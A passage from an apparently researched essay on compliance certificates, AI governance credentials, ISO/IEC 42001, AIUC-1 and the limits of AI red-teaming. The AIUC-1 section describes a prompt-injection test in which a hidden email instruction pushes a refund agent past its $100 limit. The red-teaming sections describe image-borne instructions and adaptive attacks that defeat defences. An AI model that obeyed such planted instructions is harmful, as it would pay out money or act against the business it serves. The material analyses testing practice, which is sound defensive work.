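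The test results are harder to explain, because DeepDelver found the same procedures and conclusions in all 259 Type II reports. According to each report, the auditor could not test how the company deletes a departing customer's data because no customer had left. If each company had a 95% chance of keeping every customer throughout the period, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or less than one in 500,000. All 259 reports also omitted the same word from their statement that there had been no security incidents.

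Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had described its system. Others were finished except that they had strings such as "sdf" in place of a company's name, apparently typed by Delve's staff to test the template. Delve reportedly told one customer that a draft was only a starting point, but DeepDelver compared a few drafts with the final versions and found that the only difference was the auditor's signature.

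These are allegations from anonymous, unhappy customers. The writer admits that their own company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, which gives them a reason to blame Delve. But the leaked files are public, so anyone can repeat the counts.

### Delve's denial and the official response

Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers after the leak that the claims were false and that their reports remained valid. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that after the March post, Delve disputed the allegations and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Templates could reasonably explain the 493 shared sentences, but they do not explain how 259 companies got identical test results.

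On 3 April Delve said it had found evidence of a breach by a malicious actor posing as a customer, according to a timeline by Infinity Compliance. A breach could explain the leak of the documents but not their contents. The next day Delve confirmed that it had parted ways with Y Combinator. Kaushik apologised for operational gaps during rapid growth and offered every customer a free re-audit by a new network of auditors, but he did not admit to fabricating anything. Several customers, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, had already announced they were moving to Delve's rivals.

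As of early December 2026, no court ruling, criminal charge or regulator's finding against Delve appears to be public. The AICPA has posted a notice that it is "looking into" anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It promises to act against any members who broke professional standards, and it can refer unlicensed firms to state accountancy boards.

Delve's customers may suffer even if they knew of no wrongdoing. Some handle American health data, and The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, points out that a fraudulent report could mislead such a company into believing it complies with federal privacy law. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed reports may be legally liable.

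### False certificates and empty ones

A ScrumMaster certificate is normally true but gives an employer very little information. Some privacy and security certifications were worse because they were false, if the allegations about them are right. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe skipped the annual check implied by its seal more than 1,000 times. DeepDelver alleges that auditors vouched for tests nobody had carried out, and that hundreds of companies received false passes. A TRUSTe seal could also be true but uninformative, since a site could follow all of TRUSTe's rules and still flood its visitors with spam.

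Inspecting a certifier can expose false certificates, but it does little about certificates that are accurate and prove little. The Scrum Alliance's attendance lists and test scores, for example, are presumably in order. For SOC 2, other accountants periodically review each firm's work. In May 2026 the AICPA told these reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes the new advice, which is to compare several files, often about five, when a firm looks risky. This is a good way to detect the alleged fraud, because copied test results look plausible until two reports are compared. A buyer normally can't make that comparison, since it sees only its own supplier's report.

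The new advice leaves some gaps. Peer review covers accounting firms, so it doesn't reach software vendors such as Delve. A new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols (*The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, by the software company Lema AI), and a firm that signs ready-made reports could issue hundreds in that time. The AICPA has warned auditors about contracts that give a vendor control over their judgment or their access to evidence (Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements*, 2026), but an auditor who wants the vendor's business may sign one anyway.

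Unlike agile's founders, the AICPA owns something it could withhold, the logo that companies display after a SOC 2 audit. The accountant Blake Oliver argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that the institute needs to police how the logo is used. So far the AICPA has concentrated on auditors and the standard itself. In October 2026 it proposed new criteria for SOC 2, with comments open until 15 January 2027, O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*. Better criteria could make an honest report more informative, but they would not stop an auditor from signing a report without doing the tests.

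## Certificates for AI professionals, companies and agents

A company that wants customers to trust its AI can now buy three kinds of certificate. Its staff can pass exams in AI governance, an auditor can certify how it manages AI, and testers can try to make its AI product misbehave. Sellers of all three advertise safe, trusted or responsible AI, although they examine quite different things.

### Exams in AI governance and safety

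IAPP, an association for people who work in privacy and AI governance, launched its AI Governance Professional certificate (AIGP) in 2024. The exam covers the basics of AI governance, the relevant laws and standards, and how to oversee an AI system from design to everyday use. In October 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit known for its cloud security certificate, launched the Trusted AI Safety Expert certificate (TAISE), which it created with Northeastern University. *Introducing TAISE* (Theimer, 2025) describes the TAISE exam. The AIGP details below come from IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) and *AIGP Exam*.

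| | AIGP | TAISE |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100, multiple choice | 60, multiple choice |
| Time allowed | 2 hours 45 minutes | 2 hours |
| Pass mark | 300 on a scale of 100 to 500 | 80% |
| Supervision | At a test centre or by webcam | None, and open-book |
| Price | $799 for the exam ($649 for members) | $795 for the course and two attempts |

The AIGP has no prerequisites, according to IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook*, and Theimer lists none for TAISE. IAPP advises candidates to study for at least 30 hours.

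One of IAPP's sample questions is about when an AI system is explainable. The right answer is that people can understand its input, output and functioning, and the wrong answers are that people disclosed, designed or documented them. Someone who answers correctly knows a definition but may not know how to check whether a loan-scoring system's explanations are true. The exam also includes case studies, which are harder to answer from memory, though these are also multiple choice.

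IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional* claims much more, saying that the certificate demonstrates that a person "can ensure safety and trust" in the development and use of AI. Even the leading developers can't ensure that, since testers still get harmful behaviour out of the most advanced systems. IAPP's online store describes the exam more modestly, as an assessment of knowledge.

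The gap between what the title claims and what the exam tests is wider for the Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE). The exam is open-book, which is reasonable because professionals look things up too, but it is also unproctored, so the Alliance can't tell whether the candidate, a colleague or a chatbot answered the questions. Language models did very well on practice questions for the Scrum.org exam, which has a similar format. The topics Theimer lists are mostly security, privacy, ethics and compliance, and don't include dangerous-capability evaluations or safety cases. Theimer also quotes an adviser to another training body, who praises TAISE as "a movement disguised as a credential".

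IAPP does not appear to publish the number of AIGP holders. At the 2024 launch, it announced that over 4,000 people had signed up for the training, but some may never have taken the exam. White's *Caitlyn Tobey receives the IAPP's 100,000th certification* gives a total for all the association's certificates, which is larger than the number of people certified, since Tobey alone holds five.

The AIGP also lacks the accreditation that four of IAPP's privacy certificates have from the US-based ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). IAPP (2025) says it runs the AIGP to the same standard. According to TRECCERT, which has ANAB accreditation for its personal certificates in AI management, accreditors look at how a certifier writes its exam, keeps the questions secure and renews certificates. Accreditation would therefore be good evidence that the AIGP is well run, but the exam would still test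 knowledge rather than skill.

Some newer certificates require experience. Poireault (2026), in *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027*, reports that ISC2, the non-profit that runs the long-established CISSP security qualification, plans to require four years of paid work in cybersecurity or AI for its AI security certificate. However, an active CISSP can replace the whole requirement, so a security manager who has never worked with AI could qualify. ISC2 surveyed 10,000 professionals about the job and wanted 3,000 volunteers for a trial exam in December 2026 to test whether the exam measures competence reliably. Maundrill (2026), in *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*, reports that ISACA, which certifies IT auditors, already has AI certificates in audit, security management and risk, and plans one in governance for early 2027.

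### The agile sellers move into AI

Several organisations that sell agile certificates now sell AI ones. ICAgile, an agile certification body, approves courses that lead to a certificate in the foundations of AI. Attendees who "actively participate" receive the certificate, according to the Eventbrite course listing *ICAgile Foundations of Artificial Intelligence (ICP-FAI)*. *ICA Foundations of AI Certification (ICP-FAI)*, from the training firm Cprime, says that such courses generally last two days and that the certificate never expires. Schwaber's first ScrumMaster course had the same format.

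Scaled Agile's *AI-Native Foundations* describes a two-day course for people with no experience of AI or coding. Its exam has 45 multiple-choice questions, according to Scaled Agile's *AI-Native Foundations Certification*. About a fifth of the exam covers responsible AI, governance and security, and about a third covers practical uses of AI and prompt writing.

The Project Management Institute (PMI) entered AI certification in September 2024 by acquiring Cognilytica, which certified managers of AI projects. A year later, it replaced Cognilytica's certificate with its own. PMI advertises the new certificate as "Your license to lead the future of AI" and adds "No experience required", though its agile certificate does require experience. PMI (2026) announced in June that American federal agencies could buy the AI training and certificate more quickly through a marketplace run by the Department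 of War.

Agile and AI certification also share trainers. iZenBridge's *PMI Certified Professional in Managing AI (PMI-CPMAI)™ Training and Certification* is a 21-hour course that prepares people for PMI's certificate. It costs $1,099, and the teacher's listed specialities are project management, SAFe and agile coaching. The firm behind Risk Professionals' *Certified EU AI Governance Professional* also sells Scrum courses and ready-made documents for companies seeking certification of their AI management. CertiProf, which also certifies people in Scrum, published the guide *12 AI Certifications Trending in 2026 by Role*. All five certificates in the guide's summary table are CertiProf's own, and one is for people who audit other companies' AI management.

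This is a direct commercial link between agile and AI certification, but it is weak evidence that AI safety work will lose its substance, because most of these courses teach people to use AI at work or run AI projects, not to do safety work. The link matters more for how quickly certification could spread. Schwaber and his colleagues had to build a network of trainers over years, whereas a firm that already fills Scrum classes can add an AI class within a month. Certificates could therefore become common before anyone has worked out what a competent AI governance professional does.

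### ISO/IEC 42001 for companies

The main certificate for companies is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international bodies published in December 2023. Holders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, IBM, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, according to CEPA, an American think tank. The standard covers a company's "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and records it uses to manage AI. The company has to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems.

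The certificate does not apply to a model's behaviour. CEPA points out that it does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude. Each company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose one company stops a release if more than 1 in 10,000 of its chatbot's answers contain dangerous medical advice, while another tolerates 1 in 100. Both could pass the audit if each can justify its limit, measures the error rate and acts on the result. An auditor may well discover that a company ignores its own limit (policy-practice decoupling), but is much less likely to object that the limit is too lax.

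The company first decides which products and offices the audit will cover and hires a certification body, which normally works in two stages. In the first stage, auditors read the policies, the risk assessment and the list of safeguards the company has chosen, with its reasons for leaving any out. In the second, they interview staff and check samples of records. If the company's rules require a risk review before every release, an auditor might pick five releases and ask to see the reviews. The company must correct any major failing before it gets the certificate, which usually lasts three years with a shorter audit each year. Auditors may read a red-team report but do not attack the model themselves.

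Buyers need to check what a certificate covers. AWS, Google and Microsoft hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for parts of their AI operations, which might not include the product a customer buys. Buyers should also check who issued the certificate, because ISO writes standards but doesn't issue certificates. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for certifiers, but it came out only in 2025, when some companies already held certificates. Britain's accreditation service approved its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 only in January 2026. In the United States, the accounting firm Aprio (2026) announced that ANAB had accredited it from April.

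### Bonuses for passing

For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers use AI in core parts of the business. Participants reported that company bonuses often depended on goals such as getting a system certified. This gave staff a financial reason to do the minimum, or even to lie. Two participants mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve. Participants also thought audits focused more on keeping documents than on whether the documents were any good.

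In some cases, auditors discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report. Some discussion is legitimate, because it lets the company correct an auditor who has misread a record. It becomes a problem if the auditor then leaves a valid finding out of the report, and the interviews do not show how often that happens.

Participants named the certificate for ISO 27001, an information security standard much older than the AI one. The two standards have similar audits, so similar pressures probably apply. McCormack and colleagues interviewed only 15 people, found through their own professional networks, so they can't tell how common such bonuses are. But a manager who earns a bonus for getting a certificate by December loses money if a thorough auditor finds a serious flaw in November.

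### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to complete a conformity assessment before selling them, to establish that the systems meet the Act's requirements. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, the provider carries out this assessment itself, without an outside body.

Outside bodies are involved mainly in two areas. A provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, needs an outside assessment unless it fully applies officially recognised standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the approval those products already need, which often involves an outside body. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, fall under separate rules and need no conformity assessment, but makers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

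Standards matter even where no outsider checks compliance. A provider that follows a recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers, so a regulator who disagrees has to show why. CEPA reports that the European standards bodies published the first such standard in July 2026 and that it will give providers this presumption once the European Commission formally recognises it. The standard covers how providers organise and document their quality controls. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give them the same presumption, so large companies will probably adopt both standards, while small ones may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

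The EU has postponed these obligations until December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a company that wants to reassure European customers about a high-risk system has to rely mostly on voluntary certificates and its own claims.

### Few audits use a common standard

Product certification needs a method for testing a whole AI system. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for research on audits that examine how an AI system's parts interact with each other and with their surroundings. For example, a hospital's diagnostic model may score well when tested alone but fail in use because patient records reach it in the wrong format or doctors misread its output.

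A screening of 4,259 documents found 58 that qualified. At most two of these, or fewer than 5%, referred to an established standard or certification. The documents proposed more than 28 approaches and assessed 33 qualities, from fairness to technical performance. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and most of those involved in the audits were neither external nor independent. Some authors claimed to audit a system when they had only measured the model inside it.

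Davis and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where independent auditors follow a set standard and test the whole system for system-level faults. Most of the AI audits they reviewed met only the last of these conditions, which was required for inclusion in the review.

The review is a poor guide to the market in late 2026. Davis and colleagues searched in November 2024, before most of the certificates described above existed. They searched mainly academic databases and excluded ISO standards. About two thirds of the documents were concepts or proposals for audits, and a researcher proposing a new method has less reason to follow an existing standard. The finding better supports the conclusion that certifiers had little settled research to draw on when they designed their schemes.

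### AIUC-1 for agents

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as issuing a refund or changing a database. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. The requirements fall under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Some are procedural, such as having a plan in case an agent leaks customer data. Others require outside testers to attack the agent and check whether it produces harmful content, invents facts or acts without permission.

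Suppose a shop's customer-service agent may refund up to $100. A tester could send it an email with a hidden instruction to refund $900, repeat the attempt in another language, or pretend to be the shop's manager. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would normally ask whether the shop had considered this risk and documented its response. Under AIUC-1, a tester checks whether the agent actually pays the refund. The test covers the shop's own limits and filters as well as the underlying model, so it comes closer to the system-level testing that Davis and colleagues call for. A pass is still weak evidence that the agent would resist attacks that nobody tried.

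AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors and issues the certificates, while an accredited auditor examines each company's controls and evidence. The first such auditor was Schellman, which also does SOC 2 and ISO audits. Someone outside AIUC therefore looks at the evidence, but the auditor needs AIUC's approval to do these audits.

A certificate lasts a year, and testing has to be repeated at least every quarter. This schedule suits a frequently changing product much better than a three-year certificate would. But a company that updates its agent every week will release about a dozen untested versions between quarterly tests. The supplier of the underlying model may also change the model, even if the company changes nothing.

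### Does insurance keep the certifier honest?

TRUSTe lost little when a site with its seal misbehaved. AIUC argues that insurance corrects this, because an insurer that certifies a dangerous agent has to pay for the damage. The company's founders cite earlier examples such as Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment for American fire insurers in the 1890s.

The argument works if the certifier bears the losses. Suppose it charges $20,000 for a certificate and $50,000 a year for insurance that pays out $1 million if the agent causes a disaster. A careful company's agent has a 1% chance of disaster each year, and a careless company's has a 10% chance. The expected claims are $10,000 and $100,000 a year, respectively.

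| Expected result per customer | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier pays the claims | $60,000 profit | $30,000 loss |
| Another insurer pays, certifier keeps its fee and 10% commission | $25,000 profit | $25,000 profit |
| Customer buys only the certificate | $20,000 profit | $20,000 profit |

In the first row, the certifier has a strong reason to refuse the careless company. In the other two rows, it earns the same from careless and careful companies, as TRUSTe did. New insurance businesses often arrange policies on which a larger insurer pays the claims. That insurer would have a reason to inspect the certifier's work and could stop providing cover if claims were too high, but this would discipline the certifier more slowly and less directly. Before relying on a certificate, a buyer should therefore ask who pays if the agent fails and how many certified companies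 have bought insurance.

Even an insurer that pays every claim has limited reasons to be careful. Its loss is capped at the policy limit, so a $1 billion disaster costs it no more than a $1 million one. It also has reason to prevent only the harm its policy covers, such as a wrong refund or a data leak, and might lose nothing if an agent helped someone write malware. Insurance is most useful for failures that are frequent, moderately expensive and easy to trace, because the insurer soon finds out which agents cause them. It is therefore less suited to the rare catastrophes that worry AI safety researchers than it was to fires and faulty wiring.

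AIUC-1 is too new to have a long record of insurance claims. It would be a good sign if AIUC published how many agents fail certification the first time and whether certified agents lead to fewer claims than uncertified ones. An insurer already has the claims data for this comparison if it also insures uncertified agents.

### The case for certifying early

An imperfect certificate may still be better than none. McCormack and colleagues' interviews provide evidence both for and against this. Thirteen of the 15 participants described a rush to adopt AI without proper attention to its risks, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Testing for bias was usually informal and depended on an individual employee's interest. Departments tried to leave compliance to one another. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assign that responsibility, which is a real improvement where nobody has the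 job, even if the first risk assessment is mediocre.

Certificates can also help managers get money for training, because a named course with a price and a date fits into a budget more easily than a request for "some time to think about AI risk". More than 40 organisations committed to training over 1,000 employees in AI governance, an average of about 25 each, according to IAPP's *45 Global Organizations Commit to Training AI Governance Professionals*. This training was only promised, but that is still more than many employers offer. In an ISACA poll of over 3,000 professionals, reported by Maundrill, 32% said their organisations gave no employees any AI training. ISACA sells such training, so it has an interest in the finding.

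Professions also need agreed roles. In September 2026 IAPP published a framework, introduced in Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework*, that sets out who in an organisation should oversee AI and what they need to know. Such a description helps companies write job advertisements and shows applicants what to learn. When it launched the AIGP training, IAPP argued that the field needed tens of thousands of professionals with a shared body of knowledge and a common language. Agile courses did provide a common language. But IAPP both describes the jobs and sells the certificate for them, so it has little reason to conclude that a job needs no certificate, or needs a much harder one.

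The strongest argument for certificates is that they set a minimum standard that can be raised later. TRUSTe's early rule that a site must have a privacy policy was also a minimum, but raising it would have driven away paying customers. AIUC plans to update its standard every quarter, so it will regularly have to choose between adding a requirement that some certified companies would fail and leaving the standard unchanged. ISO normally reviews its standards only about every five years, and ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023.

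## Red-teaming of AI models

To earn an AIUC-1 certificate, a company has to let outsiders attack its AI agent. Developers of large models use the same method, red-teaming, to look for dangerous behaviour before a release. The results depend heavily on how much freedom and time the attackers get.

### From war games to chatbots

In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game in which red pieces represented the enemy, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. A red team had to think like an opponent, which meant choosing its own plan. In the 1980s the National Security Agency used red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems.

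Millennium Challenge, an American military exercise in 2002, went wrong when the red team could no longer choose its own tactics. US forces ("Blue") faced a fictional state in the Persian Gulf ("Red"), led by Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general. In the simulation, Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier so that Blue could not intercept them, and launched a surprise missile attack that sank sixteen warships. The organisers refloated the ships and restarted the exercise. They then ordered Red to switch on its anti-aircraft radar so that Blue could destroy it, and not to shoot down certain aircraft carrying troops. Blue won, and a spokesman announced that the exercise had validated all the major concepts Blue was testing. Zenko (2015) calls the exercise "corrupted" in *Millennium Challenge*.

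The organisers had good reasons to restart. General Peter Pace pointed out that stopping would have wasted 13 days of experiments, and errors in the simulation had placed ships unrealistically close to Red's weapons. After the rule changes, the exercise still had a red team with a commander and a battle plan, but Blue's victory was no longer evidence that its methods worked because the organisers had decided the result in advance.

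In AI, "red-teaming" can mean a biologist spending weeks trying to get dangerous advice out of a model, or a program sending the model a fixed list of prompts overnight. In automated red-teaming, one model typically writes the attacks, the target responds, and a third model judges whether each attack worked, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). The review describes red-teaming in computer security as mature, with multi-stage attacks and structured reports, and red-teaming in AI as fragmented.

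### How the practice spread

Majumdar and his co-authors recall that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" unless they had worked in the military or computer security. Nine months later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted a public red-teaming event for AI models. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, by White House official Mislove (2023), calls it the first public assessment of its kind. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people exchanged about 165,000 messages with models from eight organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

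ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that the contestants made 2,702 submissions, or about 1.2 each. They found it rather hard to make the chatbots break their own rules but easy to make them state falsehoods. They sent an average of 74 messages each, so they could hardly have tried anything that takes days to prepare.

Governments took up the idea at about the same time. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times and directed federal agencies to develop guidelines for it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *AVISE* (2026), a paper on testing the security of AI systems, notes that the EU's AI Act also calls for adversarial testing.

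After the 2023 event, CyberScoop expected that a red-teaming industry for AI would not be easy to build. Larger companies soon began buying start-ups in the field. In 2024 the security company Protect AI bought SydeLabs, which specialised in automated red-teaming (KMWorld's *Protect AI acquires SydeLabs, forwarding comprehensive security for GenAI and LLMs*). Red Hat, a software company, bought the AI safety-testing firm Chatterbox Labs in December 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, whose tools scan AI systems for weaknesses (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026)). Promptfoo had only about 20 employees, but OpenAI said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used its tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI's Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap*. AI is still a small part of the security business.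 Of the 426 mergers and acquisitions SecurityWeek counted in 2025, 13 involved AI companies, up from eight the year before.

These firms' customers pay for software or skilled people to attack their products, and they can see whether an attack works. This makes the trade more like automated software testing than like ScrumMaster courses. But a customer who mainly wants a clean report to show others has little reason to look for the toughest tester.

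According to Promptfoo's website, teams at Anthropic and Google used the tool that OpenAI now owns (The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*). OpenAI has promised to keep it open source, which would let rivals inspect the code and continue with their own version if they came to distrust OpenAI's.

### An early diagnosis

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, asked whether red-teaming was a "silver bullet or security theater". They examined six exercises described in public reports, 104 research papers, and comments that companies and others sent to the American standards agency NIST. The exercises, which included tests of models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and the 2023 event at DEF CON, had little in common.

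| Feature | What Feffer and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A specific danger, such as a national security risk, or anything "harmful" |
| Testers | Hand-picked experts, crowdworkers and conference visitors, or other language models |
| Access | Usually the model with its guardrails, sometimes a version without them |
| Time | 30–50 minutes per task for crowds, six to seven months of testing in two exercises |
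| Publication | Examples of harmful behaviour from three of the six exercises |
| Follow-up | Often too little information to tell whether anyone had fixed the problems |

The choice of testers influenced what they found. Some crowdworkers with little time kept attacking a model in the same area because harmful answers were easy to get there. Even with thousands of participants, such an exercise could miss a danger that takes a week to uncover.

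All six exercises uncovered problems, and none led the developer to withhold the model. That could be reasonable, since a developer can fix problems before release. But without details of the fixes, outsiders had to take the developer's word that the problems had been fixed. Feffer and colleagues warned that red-teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company cites its testing as assurance without explaining what it found or changed.

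They did not dismiss red-teaming, which in every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They also acknowledged that companies may do better work in private than their public reports suggest. Their evidence therefore supports criticism of vague public claims more than criticism of the testing itself.

### What testers have learned since

At a workshop that CSET held in December 2024, participants from universities, government and companies agreed that there were still no best practices for AI red-teaming. CSET suggested that testers also attack a version of the model without guardrails. If they get dangerous answers in 40 of 100 attempts without the guardrails and in 2 of 100 with them, the guardrails are evidently stopping most of these attacks. If they succeed in 2 of 100 attempts on both versions, the low rate is not due to the guardrails,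 and either the model contains little dangerous information or the testers are not very good. A company that tested only the version with guardrails would see 2 of 100 in both cases and might wrongly credit the guardrails in the second.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published account of red-teaming inside a company. It covers more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team had carried out on over 100 AI products by October 2024. The team found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. For example, one model usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the instructions appeared in an image.

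The team also found weaknesses outside the model. In a service that used AI to process videos, an outdated piece of ordinary software could have given an attacker access to internal systems. The developers updated it and cut it off from the network. Testing the model alone would have missed this flaw, and CSET finds that most exercises test only the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red-teaming from benchmarks, which measure known kinds of harm with a fixed set of questions. A red team can look for harms that nobody has written questions about yet. Microsoft's red team only finds problems, and the product teams fix them. For the company's Phi-3 models, testers and developers repeated the cycle of attack and repair several times, because a repair can create a new weakness. Microsoft chose which cases to publish, so those cases may show its red team at its best.

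Automated red-teaming makes it easy to run thousands of attacks and report the share that succeed, and researchers have begun to ask what that percentage means. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study in which a new attack method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. The new method had 392 attempts at each request, while the older one had a single attempt. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts (1 − 0.99³⁹²), so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

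Chouldechova and colleagues sent a Llama 2 model 160 undisguised, supposedly harmful requests, 50 times each. The model was set to vary its answers a lot, and it complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% on the same model, though a different judge decided what counted as compliance.

Some of the requests weren't harmful. Of ten meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one clearly did. An attack success rate can therefore overstate a model's danger as well as understate it.

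The testers' instructions also affect how often attacks succeed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions from five real exercises for three types of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. They gave each version to the same attacking model, which produced 100 attacks per version against each of five target models, or 22,500 in all. When the instructions included worked examples, 21.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 14.4% without them. Changing the type of harm affected the odds of success almost as much as changing the target model.

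Attacks on the most heavily guarded target succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions called for physical harm in general, but only about 5% of the time when they named a particular grave danger. A company could therefore get a better result by narrowing the instructions. The effect of examples is less certain, because the five original sets of instructions also differed in other ways. Models carried out all the attacks, and people might respond differently to the same instructions. Still, the experiment supports the conclusion that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

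### What 5,000 failed attacks prove

Suppose a red team makes 5,000 attacks on a chatbot and all of them fail. If each attack independently had a probability *p* of working, the chance of 5,000 failures in a row would be

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−5,000*p*)

If each attack on a chatbot independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a red team's 5,000 attacks all fail drops to 5% when 5,000*p* is about 3. After 5,000 failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 3/5,000, or 0.06%. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't establish that. If people attack the chatbot ten million times a day, a rate of 0.06% means 6,000 successes a day. To bring the bound down to one success a day, the team would need 30 million failures in a row.

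Six thousand bad answers a day may be tolerable if they are rude jokes, but not if they help someone make a weapon. For the most serious dangers, counting failed attacks is not enough to reassure a developer, who needs some other reason to believe that the model is safe.

Even the 0.06% bound holds only if the test attacks resemble the ones people use in practice. Suppose the 5,000 attacks are 50 ideas, each worded 100 ways, and all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together. The team has then effectively run 50 tests, and the bound is about 3/50, or 6%. At ten million attempts a day, a 6% success rate would mean 600,000 successful attacks a day.

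Real attackers also learn from failure and copy whatever works. *What AI Red Teaming Looks Like Outside the Lab* (Vorbrich and Berger, 2026) cites a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on published defences for AI models. Almost no attacks had got past these defences in the original tests, but when attackers adapted to them, more than 90% of attacks succeeded. The original results may still have been accurate for the attacks the designers tried.

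### Signs of hollowing out

Red-teaming makes a system safer when someone attacks it freely, the developer fixes what they find, and the attacker tries again. Majumdar and colleagues argue that an exercise without tracked and verified fixes is "performative". A company can skip any of these steps and still truthfully say it red-teamed its product.

Freedom of attack may be the easiest to lose, because the client usually decides what testers may do. A bank might let them chat with its customer-service bot but keep them away from the account database behind it, to avoid disrupting real customers. The testers could then report no problems even if the easiest way to steal data is through that database. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that organisations often restrict the permitted attacks, give red teams too few resources, or have no way to enforce fixes. It is about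 break-ins at AI companies, for example to steal a model, but a client paying to have a model's behaviour tested has similar reasons to restrict the testers.

Fixing and retesting cost money and delay a launch, so a company in a hurry may skip them. Vorbrich and Berger write that a typical corporate programme captures how a model behaved "on one day" in situations the company's own staff imagined. They wrote this for Alice, which sells continuous testing, so they have a reason to make single tests look inadequate. But a single test does go out of date when the model or its guardrails change.

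Reusing old attacks also saves money. One of the exercises in the 2024 review produced a public collection of 38,961 attacks to help others test their models. Rerunning old attacks is useful for checking that a weakness hasn't come back. It becomes misleading when a developer has trained the model to refuse those same attacks and then presents the refusals as evidence of general safety, because the model may still fail on new ones.

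Secrecy makes all of these shortcuts harder to detect. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold details, since a list of successful attacks also helps attackers. Feffer and colleagues propose that a company that cannot publish its exact instructions to testers describe their main features instead, such as which harms they covered and whether they included examples. Readers could then at least see which harms the testers were not asked to look for.

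Nobody has measured how common these shortcuts are or whether they are becoming more so. Quick, shallow exercises already existed in 2023, alongside expert testing that took months. Many companies that now advertise red-teaming may never have done it thoroughly, which would make them more like Cram and Newell's dabblers than like organisations whose once-thorough practice has become superficial. Thorough testing could even be growing while making up a smaller share of everything called red-teaming.

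### Bug bounties, published failures and real attackers

The public exercise at DEF CON became more demanding in its second year. In 2023 contestants tried to get bad answers out of many models, while in 2024 they concentrated on reporting flaws in a single one (CSET, *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, 2024). They had to find flaws missing from the model card, the developer's public description of what the model should do, and the best submissions won prizes, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. The ScrumMaster certificate, by contrast, gained a test only after seven years, and nearly everyone passes it.

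Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for each genuine flaw they report, use the same incentive. The Scrum Alliance earns a fee when someone passes, but bounty hunters earn money only if they find a flaw, and they have no clean report to sell if they don't. However, the company decides which flaws qualify and how much to pay, so it can keep its bill low by excluding weaknesses it would rather not hear about.

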